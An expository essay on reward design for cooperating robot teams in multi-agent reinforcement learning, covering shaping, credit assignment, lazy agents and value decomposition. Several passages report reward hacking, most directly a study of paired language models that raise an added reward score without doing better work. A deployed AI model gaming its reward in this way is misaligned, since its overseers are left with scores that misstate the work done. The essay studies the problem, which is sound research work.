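# Hand-written individual rewards for cooperating robots: why they mislead, why they are sparse and what tuning them costs

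## How a team of robots learns from rewards

Robots can learn to work as a team by trial and error if a designer supplies a reward, a number that marks some outcomes as better than others. For example, a rescue team in a damaged building might have one robot that can clear rubble but cannot treat victims, and another that can treat victims but cannot get past a blocked doorway. The designer could give both robots a point whenever a victim receives treatment. This reward matches the goal exactly, but the rubble robot gets its point long after it clears the doorway, and gets the same point for doing nothing if the victim was in an open room. A point for each piece of rubble gives that robot quick feedback, but also rewards it for moving rubble that blocks nobody. In *Speaking the Language of Teamwork*, Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025) use a task of this kind, which they call Victim-Rubble, to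 test a method of rewarding cooperating agents.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by acting and receiving rewards. At each time step the world is in some *state* (where the robots, the rubble and the victims are). The robot takes an *action*, such as moving left or lifting a block. The state then changes, and the robot receives a *reward*, which may be positive, negative or zero. The robot's *policy* is the rule that turns its observations into a choice of action. In current work the policy is usually a neural network that outputs a probability for each action, and training adjusts the network so that actions that led to high reward become more likely.

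The quantity to maximise is the *discounted return*, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 100 steps adds about 0.37 to the return; at γ = 0.9, it adds less than 0.0001. A robot that does its useful work long before the reward arrives therefore has little of that reward to learn from.

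Most training happens in simulation, and researchers usually measure its length in *training steps*, each one round of observing, acting and receiving a reward. Chance affects the network's starting values, the actions the robot tries and often the layout of the map. A *random seed* is the number that starts the computer's random number generator, and researchers can reproduce a run by reusing its seed. Changing the seed changes the run and sometimes leads to quite different final behaviour, so a comparison of two rewards needs several seeds for each.

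### From one robot to a team

The standard model of a team is the cooperative Markov game, which Lin and colleagues write as $(N, S, \{A_i\}, P, R, \gamma)$. Here $N$ is the number of robots, $S$ is the set of states, and $A_i$ is the set of actions available to robot $i$. All robots act at once, and their choices form a joint action $(a_1, \dots, a_N)$. $P$ gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and joint action. $R(s, a_1, \dots, a_N)$ is the reward, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. All robots share the same reward, which Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023) write as $R_1 = R_2 = \dots = R_N = R$ in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*. The aim is to find a set of policies, one per robot, that together give the highest expected discounted return.

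Real robots rarely see the whole state. In *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Amato (2024) therefore adds observations to the model, so that each robot chooses its action from the history of its own observations and actions. The rubble robot may not have detected that a victim is waiting two rooms away, or that its teammate has already left.

R in this model is a *team reward*, a single number computed from the whole team's result and given to every robot. An *individual reward* is a number given to one robot for what it did. Replacing the team reward with individual rewards changes the problem. Du and colleagues give the example of a football team whose players start to receive a bonus for each goal they score. The players still prefer to win, but a player near the goal now has a reason to shoot when a pass would serve the team better. For robot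 teams, Wang, Damani and colleagues (2022), in *Distributed Reinforcement Learning for Robot Teams*, report that local rewards speed up learning but can also induce selfish behaviour that lowers the whole team's performance.

The choice is harder in a *heterogeneous team*, whose robots differ in abilities or assigned tasks. Lin and colleagues let identical robots share one reward function when they have the same task, but train separate functions when their tasks differ.

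### Sparse rewards, dense rewards and shaping

A *sparse reward* is zero at almost every step, while a *dense reward* carries some information at most steps. Designers often combine them. *Shape Formation for the Cooperative Transportation of Arbitrary Objects* (2026) describes robots that must position themselves under an object to carry it. Each robot's reward is the sum of four terms. The first depends on the robot's movement toward the object's footprint, so it changes with almost every move. The second penalises collisions, and the third rewards sharing the load evenly. The fourth is a fixed success reward, which is zero until every robot is inside the footprint and the load-sharing score has passed a threshold. A team that starts at random could go a very long time without meeting both conditions, and until it did, it would learn nothing from the success term.

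Adding rewards for intermediate progress is called *reward shaping*. Its best-known hazard is that a robot may collect these rewards without finishing the job, for example by stepping back and forth across a line that triggers a reward on each crossing. Potential-based shaping removes this hazard. The designer gives every state a score ψ and rewards only the change in score, $F = \gamma\psi(s') - \psi(s)$, so a robot that circles back to where it began gains nothing from the detour. *MARS-RA* (2026), a paper on credit assignment among embodied agents, uses this form because it leaves the optimal policies of the original task unchanged. Other forms of shaping do not guarantee this. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that in a team they can alter the robots' incentives toward one another and encourage free-riding.

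Designing a reward can involve many choices. In *Collaborative Task and Path Planning for Heterogeneous Robotic Teams using Multi-Agent PPO*, a paper on planetary exploration, Rubio, Richter and colleagues (2026) trained three simulated robots with different skills to visit targets on a 32-by-32 grid. Their reward is the sum of six terms, each multiplied by a *reward weight*. When a target is solved, every robot receives the same reward, whether or not it contributed, which the designers chose in order to prevent competition. An attraction term is individual and grows as a robot nears an unsolved target that needs one of its skills. Other terms penalize movement and time. Early in training, these penalties could lead robots to stand still to avoid the movement penalty, so the designers switched both off for the first phase.

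### Who earned the reward?

*Credit assignment* means working out how much each robot, and each of its actions, contributed to the team's result. A robot that has taken 200 actions before a reward arrives must single out the few that mattered. It must also work out whether the reward was due to its own good action, a teammate's, or both. If the medical robot treats a victim while the rubble robot drives in circles, a team reward also reinforces driving in circles.

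Over many repetitions, a shared reward can produce a *lazy agent*, a robot that learns to do nothing because its teammates earn the reward. Du and colleagues add that a robot has trouble telling its teammates' experiments from random changes in the environment. Limited sight adds to the problem because the robot responsible for a low reward may be out of view.

### How the training is organised

Most current methods use *centralised training with decentralised execution*. During training, usually in a simulator, the learning program can use the full state and every robot's actions. Once deployed, each robot acts on its own observations and any messages its teammates can send. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, stresses that this is a design principle shared by many different algorithms.

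The algorithms that matter most here are actor–critic methods. The actor is the policy. The critic is a second network that estimates the return to expect from a given state, V(s). After each step the program computes

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s),$$

the difference between what happened and what the critic expected, and makes the chosen action more probable if δ is positive and less probable if it is negative. *PPO* (proximal policy optimisation) is a widely used actor–critic method that restrains how far one update can move the policy. In *IPPO* (independent PPO) each robot runs PPO for itself and treats its teammates as part of the environment. That is simple, but the environment then keeps changing as the teammates learn. *MAPPO* (multi-agent PPO) keeps one actor per robot and trains them with a critic that has access to information from the whole team.

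Du and colleagues describe MAPPO as requiring all robots to share the same policy parameters. Rubio and colleagues adapt this to a mixed team by including every robot's skills in the network's inputs, so that a single network can still produce different actions for robots with different equipment.

With a team reward and one central critic for the whole state, r, V(s) and V(s′) are the same for every robot, and so is δ. The robot that opened the doorway therefore receives the same correction as the robot that drove in circles. Du and colleagues note that the standard form of the method considers only the global reward, and so assigns credit to particular agents poorly. The critic gives a better estimate of how well the team is doing, but the reward still has to separate one robot's contribution from another's.

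### Two standards for an individual reward

A designer can judge an individual reward by two standards that come from work at NASA in the late 1990s. In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, Wolpert and Tumer (1999) asked what private goals would lead a large set of independent learners to a good collective result. They called the two desirable properties factoredness and learnability. Yliniemi, Agogino and Tumer (2014), in *Multirobot Coordination for Space Exploration*, use the plainer names alignment and sensitivity.

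A robot's reward is *aligned* if the robot can raise it only by actions that also raise the team's score. Alignment can also be measured by degree. *Disentangling Successor Features for Coordination in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Van Stralen and colleagues, 2022) uses the share of pairs of joint moves in which the robot's reward and the team's score change in the same direction.

A reward is *sensitive* if it depends mostly on the robot's own actions and little on those of its teammates. Wolpert and Tumer treat this as a ratio of signal to noise. In the notation of Kim and colleagues, with $g_i$ for robot i's reward, $z_i$ for its own move and $z_{-i}$ for everyone else's,

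$$\lambda_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,|g_i(z) - g_i(z_{-i}, z_i')|}{\mathbb{E}\,|g_i(z) - g_i(z_{-i}', z_i)|}.$$

The numerator is the average change in the reward when only robot i changes its move. The denominator is the average change when robot i repeats its move and the others change theirs. A high ratio means the robot can detect the effect of its own behaviour.

A reward can be aligned with the team's goal without depending much on a robot's own actions, and the reverse is also possible. In a team of 100 robots that contribute equally and additively, a team reward is perfectly aligned, but each robot controls only 1 percent of it. *Learning Sequences of Actions in Collectives of Autonomous Agents*, by Tumer, Agogino and Wolpert, gives an example of the opposite case, with two agents on a row of six squares that holds one token worth 5 and another worth 10. If each agent collects a different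 token, the team scores 15. If the agent with the smaller token takes the larger one first, its own reward rises from 5 to 10, but the team's score falls from 15 to 10 because its partner arrives too late and neither agent has time to reach the other token. Rewarding each agent for the tokens it picks up makes its reward depend heavily on its own moves, but in this case it also rewards the agent for making the team worse off.

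Both faults hurt performance when the same researchers ran a larger version, with ten agents collecting tokens on a 100-square grid. Agents that learned from their own token counts did worse than agents moving at random, because they all headed for the most valuable tokens. Those that learned from the team's total did better but learned slowly, and a team of 100 on a larger grid had even more trouble. These simulated worlds are small and their agents identical, so the size of the effects may not carry over to robots.

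The robots' different jobs complicate individual rewards in the rescue team. A point for each piece of rubble cleared is a sensitive reward for the rubble robot, but it is aligned only if the rubble blocks the medical robot's path to a victim. A point for each victim treated, given only to the medical robot, looks like an individual reward, but it is not very sensitive because it depends on the rubble robot when doorways are blocked. Under this scheme, the rubble robot gets no reward for the clearing that made the treatment possible.

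Researchers disagree about where a reward with both properties should come from. One approach is for the designer, who knows the task, to specify what to reward each robot for and by how much. Another, which follows from Wolpert and Tumer's work, derives each robot's reward from the team's score, for instance by subtracting the score the team would have had without that robot. In a third, from Lin and colleagues, a language model reads a description of the task and judges whether each robot's action helped the team, and those judgements are used to train a dense reward for each robot. These approaches differ in whether the reward reaches the robot whose action made the difference, whether it comes often enough to learn from, and how much tuning it takes before the robots do what the designer intended.

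## The case for writing each robot's reward by hand

The designer of a robot team usually knows a good deal about the job before training starts. In the rescue example, the rubble robot has to reach a doorway, lift the blocks and move on, and the medical robot has to find a victim and stay until the treatment is over. Individual rewards let the designer pass this knowledge on to the robots, which would have to discover it all by chance if they had only a team reward.

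Rewarding each stage matters more as the job gets longer. Suppose a job has five stages, a robot chooses among six behaviours at each stage, and one wrong choice spoils the attempt. A robot that chooses at random will finish the job about once in 7,776 attempts (6⁵), and if only the finished job earns a reward, it learns almost nothing until then. If each correct stage earns its own reward, the robot needs about six tries per stage, or thirty in all. Real tasks are rarely this simple, but a physical robot has to carry out every attempt in real time, so thousands of failures are impractical.

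A robot can also often compute a reward for its own progress from its own sensors, for example by checking whether its gripper holds something or whether it has moved closer to home. It needs no messages from its teammates, and their luck does not affect the reward. Such a reward is sensitive in the sense defined earlier, but whether it is also aligned depends on the task.

### Separate rewards for separate subgoals

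Maja Matarić developed this position in *Interaction and Intelligent Behavior* (1994), which proposed two kinds of reward for groups of robots in noisy surroundings. *Heterogeneous reward functions* give a separate reward for each subgoal, such as picking up an object or bringing it home. ("Heterogeneous" describes the mix of rewards, so the robots can be identical.) *Progress estimators* give small positive or negative rewards while a robot is still working towards a subgoal. For example, a robot carrying an object might get a small reward as it nears home and a small penalty as it moves away.

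Matarić (1996), in *Learning in Multi-Robot Systems*, points out that designers build their knowledge into the reward anyway, usually in an ad hoc way. A robot in the real world has several goals, some at once and some in sequence, and Matarić considered it more natural to reward each of them than to combine them into a single goal function. When a subgoal itself takes a long series of actions, rewarding only its completion is not enough, so progress estimators give the robot feedback along the way. They make the robot less sensitive to occasional errors and less likely to be rewarded by accident for the wrong behaviour. Matarić's program also used them to decide when to switch behaviours, which kept robots from thrashing.

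The main test was a foraging task in which four wheeled robots with grippers had to collect pucks and bring them home. Each robot already had five behaviours (avoiding, dispersing, searching, homing and resting), and grasping and dropping were automatic. The robot had to learn which behaviour suited which situation. Four yes-or-no facts defined the situation: whether the robot had a puck, whether it was at home, whether another robot was near, and whether it was night-time. There were only 16 situations, but the robots could not explore them quickly or evenly because the world was noisy and other robots kept changing it.

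Matarić compared three ways of rewarding the robots, averaging results over twenty trials. The first combined subgoal rewards with progress estimators, and the second used subgoal rewards alone. The third was ordinary *Q-learning* with a single reward for dropping a puck at home. In Q-learning, a robot keeps a table with one value, Q(s, a), for each action a in each situation s. Each value is an estimate of the expected return, and the robot normally picks the action with the highest value.

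Matarić concluded that subgoal rewards and progress estimators make learning possible in complex, changing worlds and speed it up. She measured success as the percentage of the "correct policy" that the robots learned, so the experiment shows how closely they approached a solution the designer already had. It also mainly concerns how often a reward arrives, not whether the reward should go to one robot or to the whole team.

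### Foraging with local, global and shaped rewards

In *Reward and Diversity in Multirobot Foraging* (1999), Tucker Balch trained teams of one to eight identical simulated robots to collect red and blue objects and drop each one in the bin of its colour. The robots chose among six ready-made behaviours: wandering, staying near home, approaching the closest red or blue object, and heading for the red or blue bin. Nine yes-or-no features, such as "a red object is visible" or "a blue object is in the gripper", described a robot's situation, giving up to 512 combinations. Every robot started with a random Q-table and learned under one of three rewards.

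- The *local* reward went only to the robot that delivered an object.
- The *global* reward went to every robot whenever any of them delivered an object. It is a team reward, and the robots had to communicate to share it.
- The *shaped* reward followed Matarić's design and paid each robot for completing parts of the task.

The shaped reward is a sum of three terms:

$$R_{\text{shaped}} = R_{\text{event}} + R_{\text{intruder}} + R_{\text{progress}}$$

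With letters standing for the positive amounts that the designer has to choose, the event and progress terms are

$$R_{\text{event}} = \begin{cases} a & \text{if the robot just delivered an object} \\ b & \text{if it just picked one up} \\ -c & \text{if it just dropped one outside a bin} \\ -d & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$$R_{\text{progress}} = \begin{cases} p & \text{if it holds an object and moved towards the bin} \\ -q & \text{if it holds an object and moved away from the bin} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

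The intruder term penalizes a robot for getting in the others' way for too long. Balch left it out because the ready-made behaviours already avoided other robots. Matarić had set the default reward to zero, but Balch made it negative because that made Q-learning converge faster.

Even with this short formula, a robot can increase its total reward by repeatedly picking up and dropping the same object if b is much larger than c, or by carrying an object back and forth if p is larger than q. A designer who knows the task can foresee both problems and choose the amounts to avoid them.

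Balch ran thousands of trials in five randomly generated arenas and counted the objects each team delivered in a fixed time. Robots learned the task under all three rewards. The local and shaped rewards gave nearly identical results, with no statistically significant difference from the best team Balch had programmed by hand. The global reward did worst. In teams of eight, robots with the shaped reward reached a stable policy soonest.

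Balch also tested the local reward on one and two physical robots. The robots first ran in the laboratory with random policies, then trained in simulation, and then ran in the laboratory again with the learned tables. In five repetitions for each team size, they collected far more objects after training than before.

The local reward worked well because deliveries add up. If $n_i$ is the number of objects that robot i delivers, the team's score is

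$$G = n_1 + n_2 + \dots + n_N.$$

When a robot makes one more delivery, its own count and the team's score rise by the same amount. Rewarding each robot for its own deliveries therefore closely matches the team's goal, though not perfectly, because robots can block one another and draw on the same supply of objects. A global reward, which every robot receives for any delivery, has the same goal but is much noisier. In a team of eight equally good robots, seven of every eight rewards a robot receives are for another robot's delivery, which can eventually produce a lazy agent that contributes little.

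The same kind of reward failed in the token world of Tumer and colleagues, probably because the tokens differed in value. In Balch's arena every object was worth the same, so a robot lost little by taking the nearest one.

Balch's results support rewarding the robot that made the delivery, but they support elaborate shaping less strongly. The extra terms shortened training but did not improve the final result. Balch preferred rewards tied directly to performance, which are more general and contain less of the programmer's bias, and recommended shaping mainly when robots must learn quickly. The ready-made behaviours also gave every team a head start, because they already contained much of what the designer knew about foraging.

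### A soccer team with no goalkeeper

Robot soccer gave the opposite result. In *Learning Roles* (Balch, 1997), teams of four simulated robots learned by playing against a fixed, hand-programmed team of three forwards and a goalkeeper. Each learning robot could move to the ball, get behind the ball or move to the back of the field. Its only input was whether it was behind the ball.

Under the global reward, every robot received 1 when its team scored and −1 when the opponent scored. The local reward gave the same amounts, but only to the robot closest to the ball at that moment. Each experiment had ten runs of 100 games, and each game lasted ten goals. Teams with the global reward won by an average of 6 to 4, even counting the games at the start of training. Teams with the local reward lost by 4 to 6.

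In all ten runs, every locally rewarded robot became a forward. A goalkeeper is often the robot closest to the ball when the opponent scores but almost never when its own team does, so under the local reward it collects penalties and almost no positive rewards. The ten globally rewarded teams each divided up the work, with one forward, one or two goalkeepers, and one or two robots that always tried to get behind the ball.

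Robots with the local reward learned faster, but they settled on the wrong behaviour. After 100 games, they changed their policies about 0.05 times per game, compared with 0.25 for the others.

Balch measured the variety within a team by its *social entropy*,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

where robots with the same policy form a group and $p_i$ is the share of the team in group i. A team of four identical robots has an entropy of 0, and four different robots have an entropy of 2. The locally rewarded soccer teams had an entropy of 0 and the globally rewarded ones 1.5. In soccer the more varied teams won, while in foraging the more varied teams collected less. Balch suspected that the task explains this, since one robot can forage alone but soccer needs a team.

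A local reward that rewarded the goalkeeper for blocking shots would probably have helped, so a defender of hand-written rewards can argue that this one was simply badly designed. But to write a better one, the designer would first have to know how many goalkeepers the team needs and how much a block is worth compared with a goal. The opposing team shows how hard that is, because the designer chose its formation and it lost to formations that the robots found with a team reward. Balch chose the global reward for a RoboCup simulator team in *Integrating Learning with Motor Schema-Based Control for a Robot Soccer Team*.

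Matarić had also found cases in which rewarding a robot for its own progress was not enough. In an experiment on social learning that Balch describes, three foraging robots received a reward with three parts: one for progress towards the robot's current goal, one for repeating what another robot did, and one that followed the other robots' rewards. The robots performed best with all three parts and did not settle on a stable behaviour without them. The designer still wrote this reward by hand, but had to take the robot's teammates into account.

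### Potential-based shaping

Rewards for progress can also lead a robot away from its goal. Devlin (2013), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Knowledge-Based, Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describes an early case in which a program was being trained to ride a bicycle to a destination. The designers added a reward for staying balanced, and the program learned to ride in circles because that earned more reward than arriving.

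The rubble robot could do something similar. Suppose it can be in three states: away from a blocked doorway (A), at the doorway (B), or finished, with the doorway clear (C). Clearing the doorway earns a reward of 10 and ends the episode. To help, the designer adds a reward of 5 for every arrival at the doorway. With a discount factor of 0.9, a robot that drives to the doorway and clears it gets a return of 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14. A robot that drives back and forth between A and B forever gets 5 + 0.81 × 5 + 0.81² × 5 + …, or about 26.3, so a robot that gets better at maximizing its return becomes less likely to clear the doorway.

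Potential-based shaping is the main safeguard against this. In Devlin's notation, with Φ for a state's score, the extra reward for a move from state s to state s′ is

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

In the example, let Φ be 5 at the doorway and 0 in the other two states.

| Move | Reward for the task | Shaping reward F | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 | 4.5 |
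| B to A | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5 | −5 |
| B to C | 10 | 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5 | 5 |

A round trip from A to B and back now returns 4.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0. Going straight to the doorway and clearing it returns 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9, the same as the robot would have earned without shaping (0.9 × 10). The robot still gets quick feedback because it receives 4.5 as soon as it reaches the doorway.

The same cancellation happens on any path. Over T steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

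$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The score of each state along the way is added to the sum when the robot arrives and subtracted when it leaves, so only the scores of the first and last states remain. If the designer gives every final state a score of zero, the total is −Φ(s₀), which the robot's actions cannot change.

Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that this kind of shaping leaves the best policy for a single robot unchanged. Devlin also cites a 2003 proof by Eric Wiewiora that helps explain why. A Q-learning robot with shaping behaves exactly like a robot that has no shaping but starts with the values of Φ in its Q-table. The designer's knowledge therefore serves as a first guess, which experience can correct.

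In a team, the best policy for one robot depends on what the others do. Researchers therefore often look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of policies, one per robot, in which no robot can increase its own return by changing only its own policy. Devlin and Daniel Kudenko showed in 2011 that potential-based shaping preserves the Nash equilibria of the original problem and adds no new ones. If the other robots' policies are held fixed, the remaining robot faces a single-robot problem, in which shaping shifts the return of every policy by the same amount. A change of policy that did not increase the robot's return before shaping therefore does not increase it afterwards. Each robot can have its own Φ, so the designer can guide the rubble robot and the medical robot differently.

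This is weaker than the guarantee for a single robot, because a team can have several equilibria and shaping can affect which one it reaches, sometimes for the better. In one of Devlin's experiments, two agents had to reach separate goals on a small grid without colliding, and Φ increased as an agent approached its goal. One type of learner, which kept a value for every combination of the two agents' moves, failed to learn a suitable policy without shaping but quickly learned a good one with it. With other settings, the learners succeeded without shaping but learned better policies with it.

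Shaping can also lead a team to a worse equilibrium. Suppose the rubble robot and the medical robot each choose a wing of a building. The team scores 10 if both go west, 6 if both go east and 0 if they split up. Both going east is an equilibrium, since a robot that goes west alone brings the score down to 0. If the designer believes that most victims are in the east and gives those rooms higher scores, the team may settle there and earn 6 instead of 10, even though the guarantee still holds.

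Shaping also does not fix a reward that was wrong to begin with. Adding it to Balch's local soccer reward would preserve that reward's equilibria, including any in which nobody defends the goal.

Someone also has to write Φ. Distance to the goal works on an open grid, but in a damaged building it can give a high score to a spot on the wrong side of a wall. Devlin describes an alternative that starts from a plan of the main steps and sets Φ to the current step's number times a scaling factor. The designer must then supply the task knowledge the planner uses and choose the factor, and plans made separately for several robots may conflict. According to Devlin, methods that construct Φ automatically usually do better than no shaping but worse than shaping based on a designer's knowledge, which is a point in favour of writing rewards by hand.

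### Hand-written rewards in 2026

Designers still combine rewards for events and progress much as Matarić did. Rubio and colleagues' planetary explorers and the object-carrying robots described earlier both learn from such rewards. A third example is *DC-Ada* (Alqithami, 2026), which deals with robots whose sensors differ from those their controller was trained with. One of its three tasks is search and rescue. The table lists the reward terms, with the explorers' terms shown before weighting.

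| Work | Terms for the robot's own behaviour | Terms for the team's result |
|---|---|---|
| Rubio and colleagues | A reward for being near an unsolved target that needs one of its skills; −1 for entering a target that needs none of them; −1 per move | An equal share of 1 for each solved target; a cost for time while targets remain; 1 for solving them all |
| *Shape Formation for the Cooperative Transportation of Arbitrary Objects* | A reward for approaching the object's footprint; 0.1 per step inside it; −0.5 for a collision | Up to 2 per step for sharing the load evenly; 5 for a successful formation |
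| Alqithami (search and rescue) | None | −0.1 per step; 5 per victim found; 20 per victim rescued; smaller bonuses for victims' health and for area covered |

Two of the three rewards mix individual and team terms. The third, the rescue reward, is entirely a team reward, though a designer chose every amount in it. So hand-written rewards in current use are often less individual than the purest version of the argument implies.

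None of the three uses strictly potential-based progress terms. A planetary explorer that waits beside an unsolved target keeps earning the reward for being near it. Rubio and colleagues limit the problem by making this term much smaller than the others. The transport robots earn 0.1 for every step they spend under the object, which does little harm because staying there is part of their task.

With five targets on the map, the explorers solved all of them in 99 percent of 100 random test environments. They did so in 95 percent with six targets and 91 percent with seven. Rubio and colleagues also compared the robots with the best solutions from an exhaustive search. With five targets, the robots achieved 86 percent of the optimum for time left at the end and 92 percent for movement saved. With seven, they achieved 73 and 84 percent. Rubio and colleagues attribute the difference to the reward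 weights, which favoured saving movement over saving time. They also had to readjust the attraction reward for the larger number of targets.

The load-sharing term in the transport task shows how much a designer can put into a single number. If $\hat{L}$ lists the share of the object's weight that each of n robots carries, the term is

$$S_{\text{load}} = 2\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}\,\lVert\hat{L}\rVert}\right)^{10}.$$

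Three robots that each carry a third of the weight receive the maximum of 2. If one carries half and the others a quarter each, the term falls to about 1.1, well below the 1.6 that a team of three needs for the success reward. The high exponent makes the term drop steeply as the load becomes uneven, which strongly rewards the robots for continuing to correct their positions.

In simulation, between 94 and 100 percent of teams formed a balanced support under simple objects without obstacles, depending on the number of robots. Objects with holes and uneven weight were harder, and teams of three succeeded in only 74 percent of those runs. *Shape Formation for the Cooperative Transportation of Arbitrary Objects* also compared the learned policies with a method that spreads robots evenly under the object without accounting for its weight. Teams of three succeeded in 90 percent of runs with the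 learned policies and 14 percent with the other method. With 20 robots, the two were almost equal, at 97 and 96 percent. The designers' knowledge of how loads balance therefore helped most when there were few robots and each one's position mattered. The robots in these tests were identical, so the reward did not have to account for different jobs.

Alqithami's results raise doubts about the rewards themselves. The method leaves a trained controller unchanged and gives each robot a small network that adjusts its sensor readings before they reach the controller. It tries random changes to these networks and keeps those that raise the team's reward in a short test run. With the most severe sensor differences, the adapted teams rescued two victims in 14.7 percent of episodes, against 12.5 percent for unadapted teams, but their average reward was lower, at 15.2 compared with 16.1.

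The gap was wider in a mapping task, where a team succeeded if it explored at least 75 percent of the area. Adapted teams succeeded in 12.4 percent of episodes and unadapted teams in 4.0 percent, although the unadapted teams had a slightly higher average reward. Only the difference in success was too large to attribute to chance. A designer who compared the teams by reward alone would have had no reason to choose the adapted ones.

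The warehouse task suggests how this can happen. Its reward includes 100 points for each delivered package and a small amount at every step for each robot's closeness to its next target, either a package or a drop-off point. With the most severe sensor differences, teams delivered fewer than 0.18 packages per episode on average, worth less than 18 points, but their average rewards were between 234 and 269. Nearly all of that came from the closeness reward, which the designer had included only to guide robots towards making deliveries.

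## The case for deriving each robot's credit from the team's score

Balch's locally rewarded soccer team ended up without a goalkeeper because the designer chose in advance which events would earn a reward, and chose badly. Researchers in the tradition of Wolpert and Tumer would say that the designer should not have made that choice, because only the team's score defines what the designer wants and any other reward is a guess about what will raise it. On this view, a training program should compute or learn each robot's credit from the team's score.

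### One reward for the whole team

The simplest way to follow this principle is to give every robot the team's score as its reward. A robot can then raise its own reward only by raising the team's score, and the designer does not need to know which robot should do what. Balch's soccer robots worked out their own division of labour with this kind of reward. The designers of Pistonball, a task in which a row of pistons moves a ball, eventually returned to one shared reward.

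The drawback is that the team's score is a noisy measure of what one robot did. Balch's foraging robots did worst with a global reward, and a robot in a team of 100 may control only about 1 percent of the score it learns from. Suppose it is comparing two actions, one that always earns the team a point and one that never does, while each of its 99 teammates earns a point half the time. The better action raises the average score by 1, but chance variation in the teammates' points has a standard deviation of about 5. The robot would have to try each action about 200 times for the difference to reach two standard errors. In a team of four, about six tries of each would be enough. The real problem is harder because the teammates are also learning, so their behaviour changes during those 200 tries.

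The noise matters most when rewards are rare. *Scaling up Energy-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Mission-Oriented Drone Networks* (2026) compares individual and shared rewards for drones that carry out tasks on a grid. Individual rewards did significantly better with 6 or 8 tasks on the map, but the gap narrowed with 10, when drones found rewards more easily. This result shows that robots benefit from individual credit, but not whether a designer should write that credit or a program should derive it from the team's score.

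### Lazy agents

A shared reward can produce lazy agents because an idle robot is still rewarded for its teammates' successes. An agent can also become lazy because its early attempts get in a teammate's way. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) describes a simple task in which one agent learns something useful while the other is still experimenting. The experiments disrupt the first agent's work and lower the team reward, so the second agent learns to stop trying. In the paper's test, even a single central learner controlling both agents settled on a policy in which only one of them was active.

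The rescue team could have the same problem. Suppose the medical robot can already treat four victims per run without help. When the rubble robot experiments, it has a 50 percent chance of pushing debris into the medical robot's path, so that one fewer victim is treated, and a 10 percent chance of opening a room with two more victims. On average, each experiment changes the score by −0.5 + 0.2 = −0.3. Parking in a corner changes it by 0, so the robot learns to park, even though a skilled rubble robot would add two victims to every run.

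Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2023), in *Discovering Causality for Efficient Cooperation in Multi-Agent Environments*, suggest that laziness may arise when agents fail to recognise whether they caused the reward. They estimate whether each agent's observations have a causal link to the team reward and penalise agents for which they find none. Liu, Pu and colleagues (2023), in *Lazy Agents*, find that when rewards are sparse, lazy agents damage both exploration and the use of what the team has already learned. To counter this, they add two "diligence" rewards, one individual and one collaborative. They use a learned model, which predicts how the world outside the agents changes, to judge what difference the agents' actions made. With these rewards, they achieved state-of-the-art results on several tasks, including sparse-reward versions of StarCraft combat and simulated football.

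Extra rewards do not always help. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, trained pairs of language models in which one planned and monitored the work and the other carried it out. One model often came to dominate while the other contributed little, sometimes returning an empty answer or copying its partner. Zhang and colleagues then added a score for each turn from a separate model, but the problem remained. They attribute this to reward hacking, in which a learner raises the added score without doing better work. These agents were not robots, but the finding illustrates the worry about rewards that do not come from the team's result.

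### Splitting the shared reward

A program can keep the team reward and learn how much each robot contributes to it, instead of adding rewards. The starting point is $Q_{\text{tot}}(s, a)$, the return the team can expect if it takes joint action $a$ in state $s$. Three well-known methods break this number down in different ways.

**VDN** (value-decomposition networks), the method of Sunehag and colleagues, treats the team's value as a sum:

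$$Q_{\text{tot}} = Q_1(o_1, a_1) + Q_2(o_2, a_2) + \dots + Q_N(o_N, a_N).$$

Here $o_i$ is what robot i has observed. The program adjusts all the parts together until their sum predicts the team's return. After training, each robot picks the action with the highest value in its own part, and these choices together give the highest sum.

**QMIX** replaces the sum with a neural network $f$ that can combine the parts in more complicated ways, as long as raising one robot's value never lowers the team's:

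$$Q_{\text{tot}} = f(Q_1, \dots, Q_N; s), \qquad \frac{\partial Q_{\text{tot}}}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0.$$

This lets QMIX represent a task that earns 10 points only if one robot clears a doorway and another treats the victim behind it. A sum can only approximate those values. Neither QMIX nor a sum can represent a task in which two robots score 10 if they search the same wing of a building and 0 if they split up. Going west is better for one robot only if the other also goes west, but both methods require each robot to rank its actions without knowing what the others will choose. A sum's best approximation is 5 for every combination.

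**COMA** (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients) trains a central critic to estimate the value of each joint action. It then gives robot i the credit

$$A_i = Q(s, a) - \sum_{a_i'} \pi_i(a_i' \mid o_i)\, Q\big(s, (a_{-i}, a_i')\big),$$

where $\pi_i$ is the robot's policy and $a_{-i}$ stands for the other robots' actions. The second term is a *counterfactual baseline*, the average value if this robot chose again and the others did the same as before. For example, suppose the critic expects 8 points if the rubble robot lifts a block and 2 if it waits, and the robot does each half the time. The baseline is 5, so lifting gets a credit of +3 and waiting −3.

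COMA's critic becomes hard to train in large teams. As Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) point out in *COSAC*, the number of joint actions it must cover grows exponentially with the number of agents. Ten robots with five actions each have almost 9.8 million joint actions.

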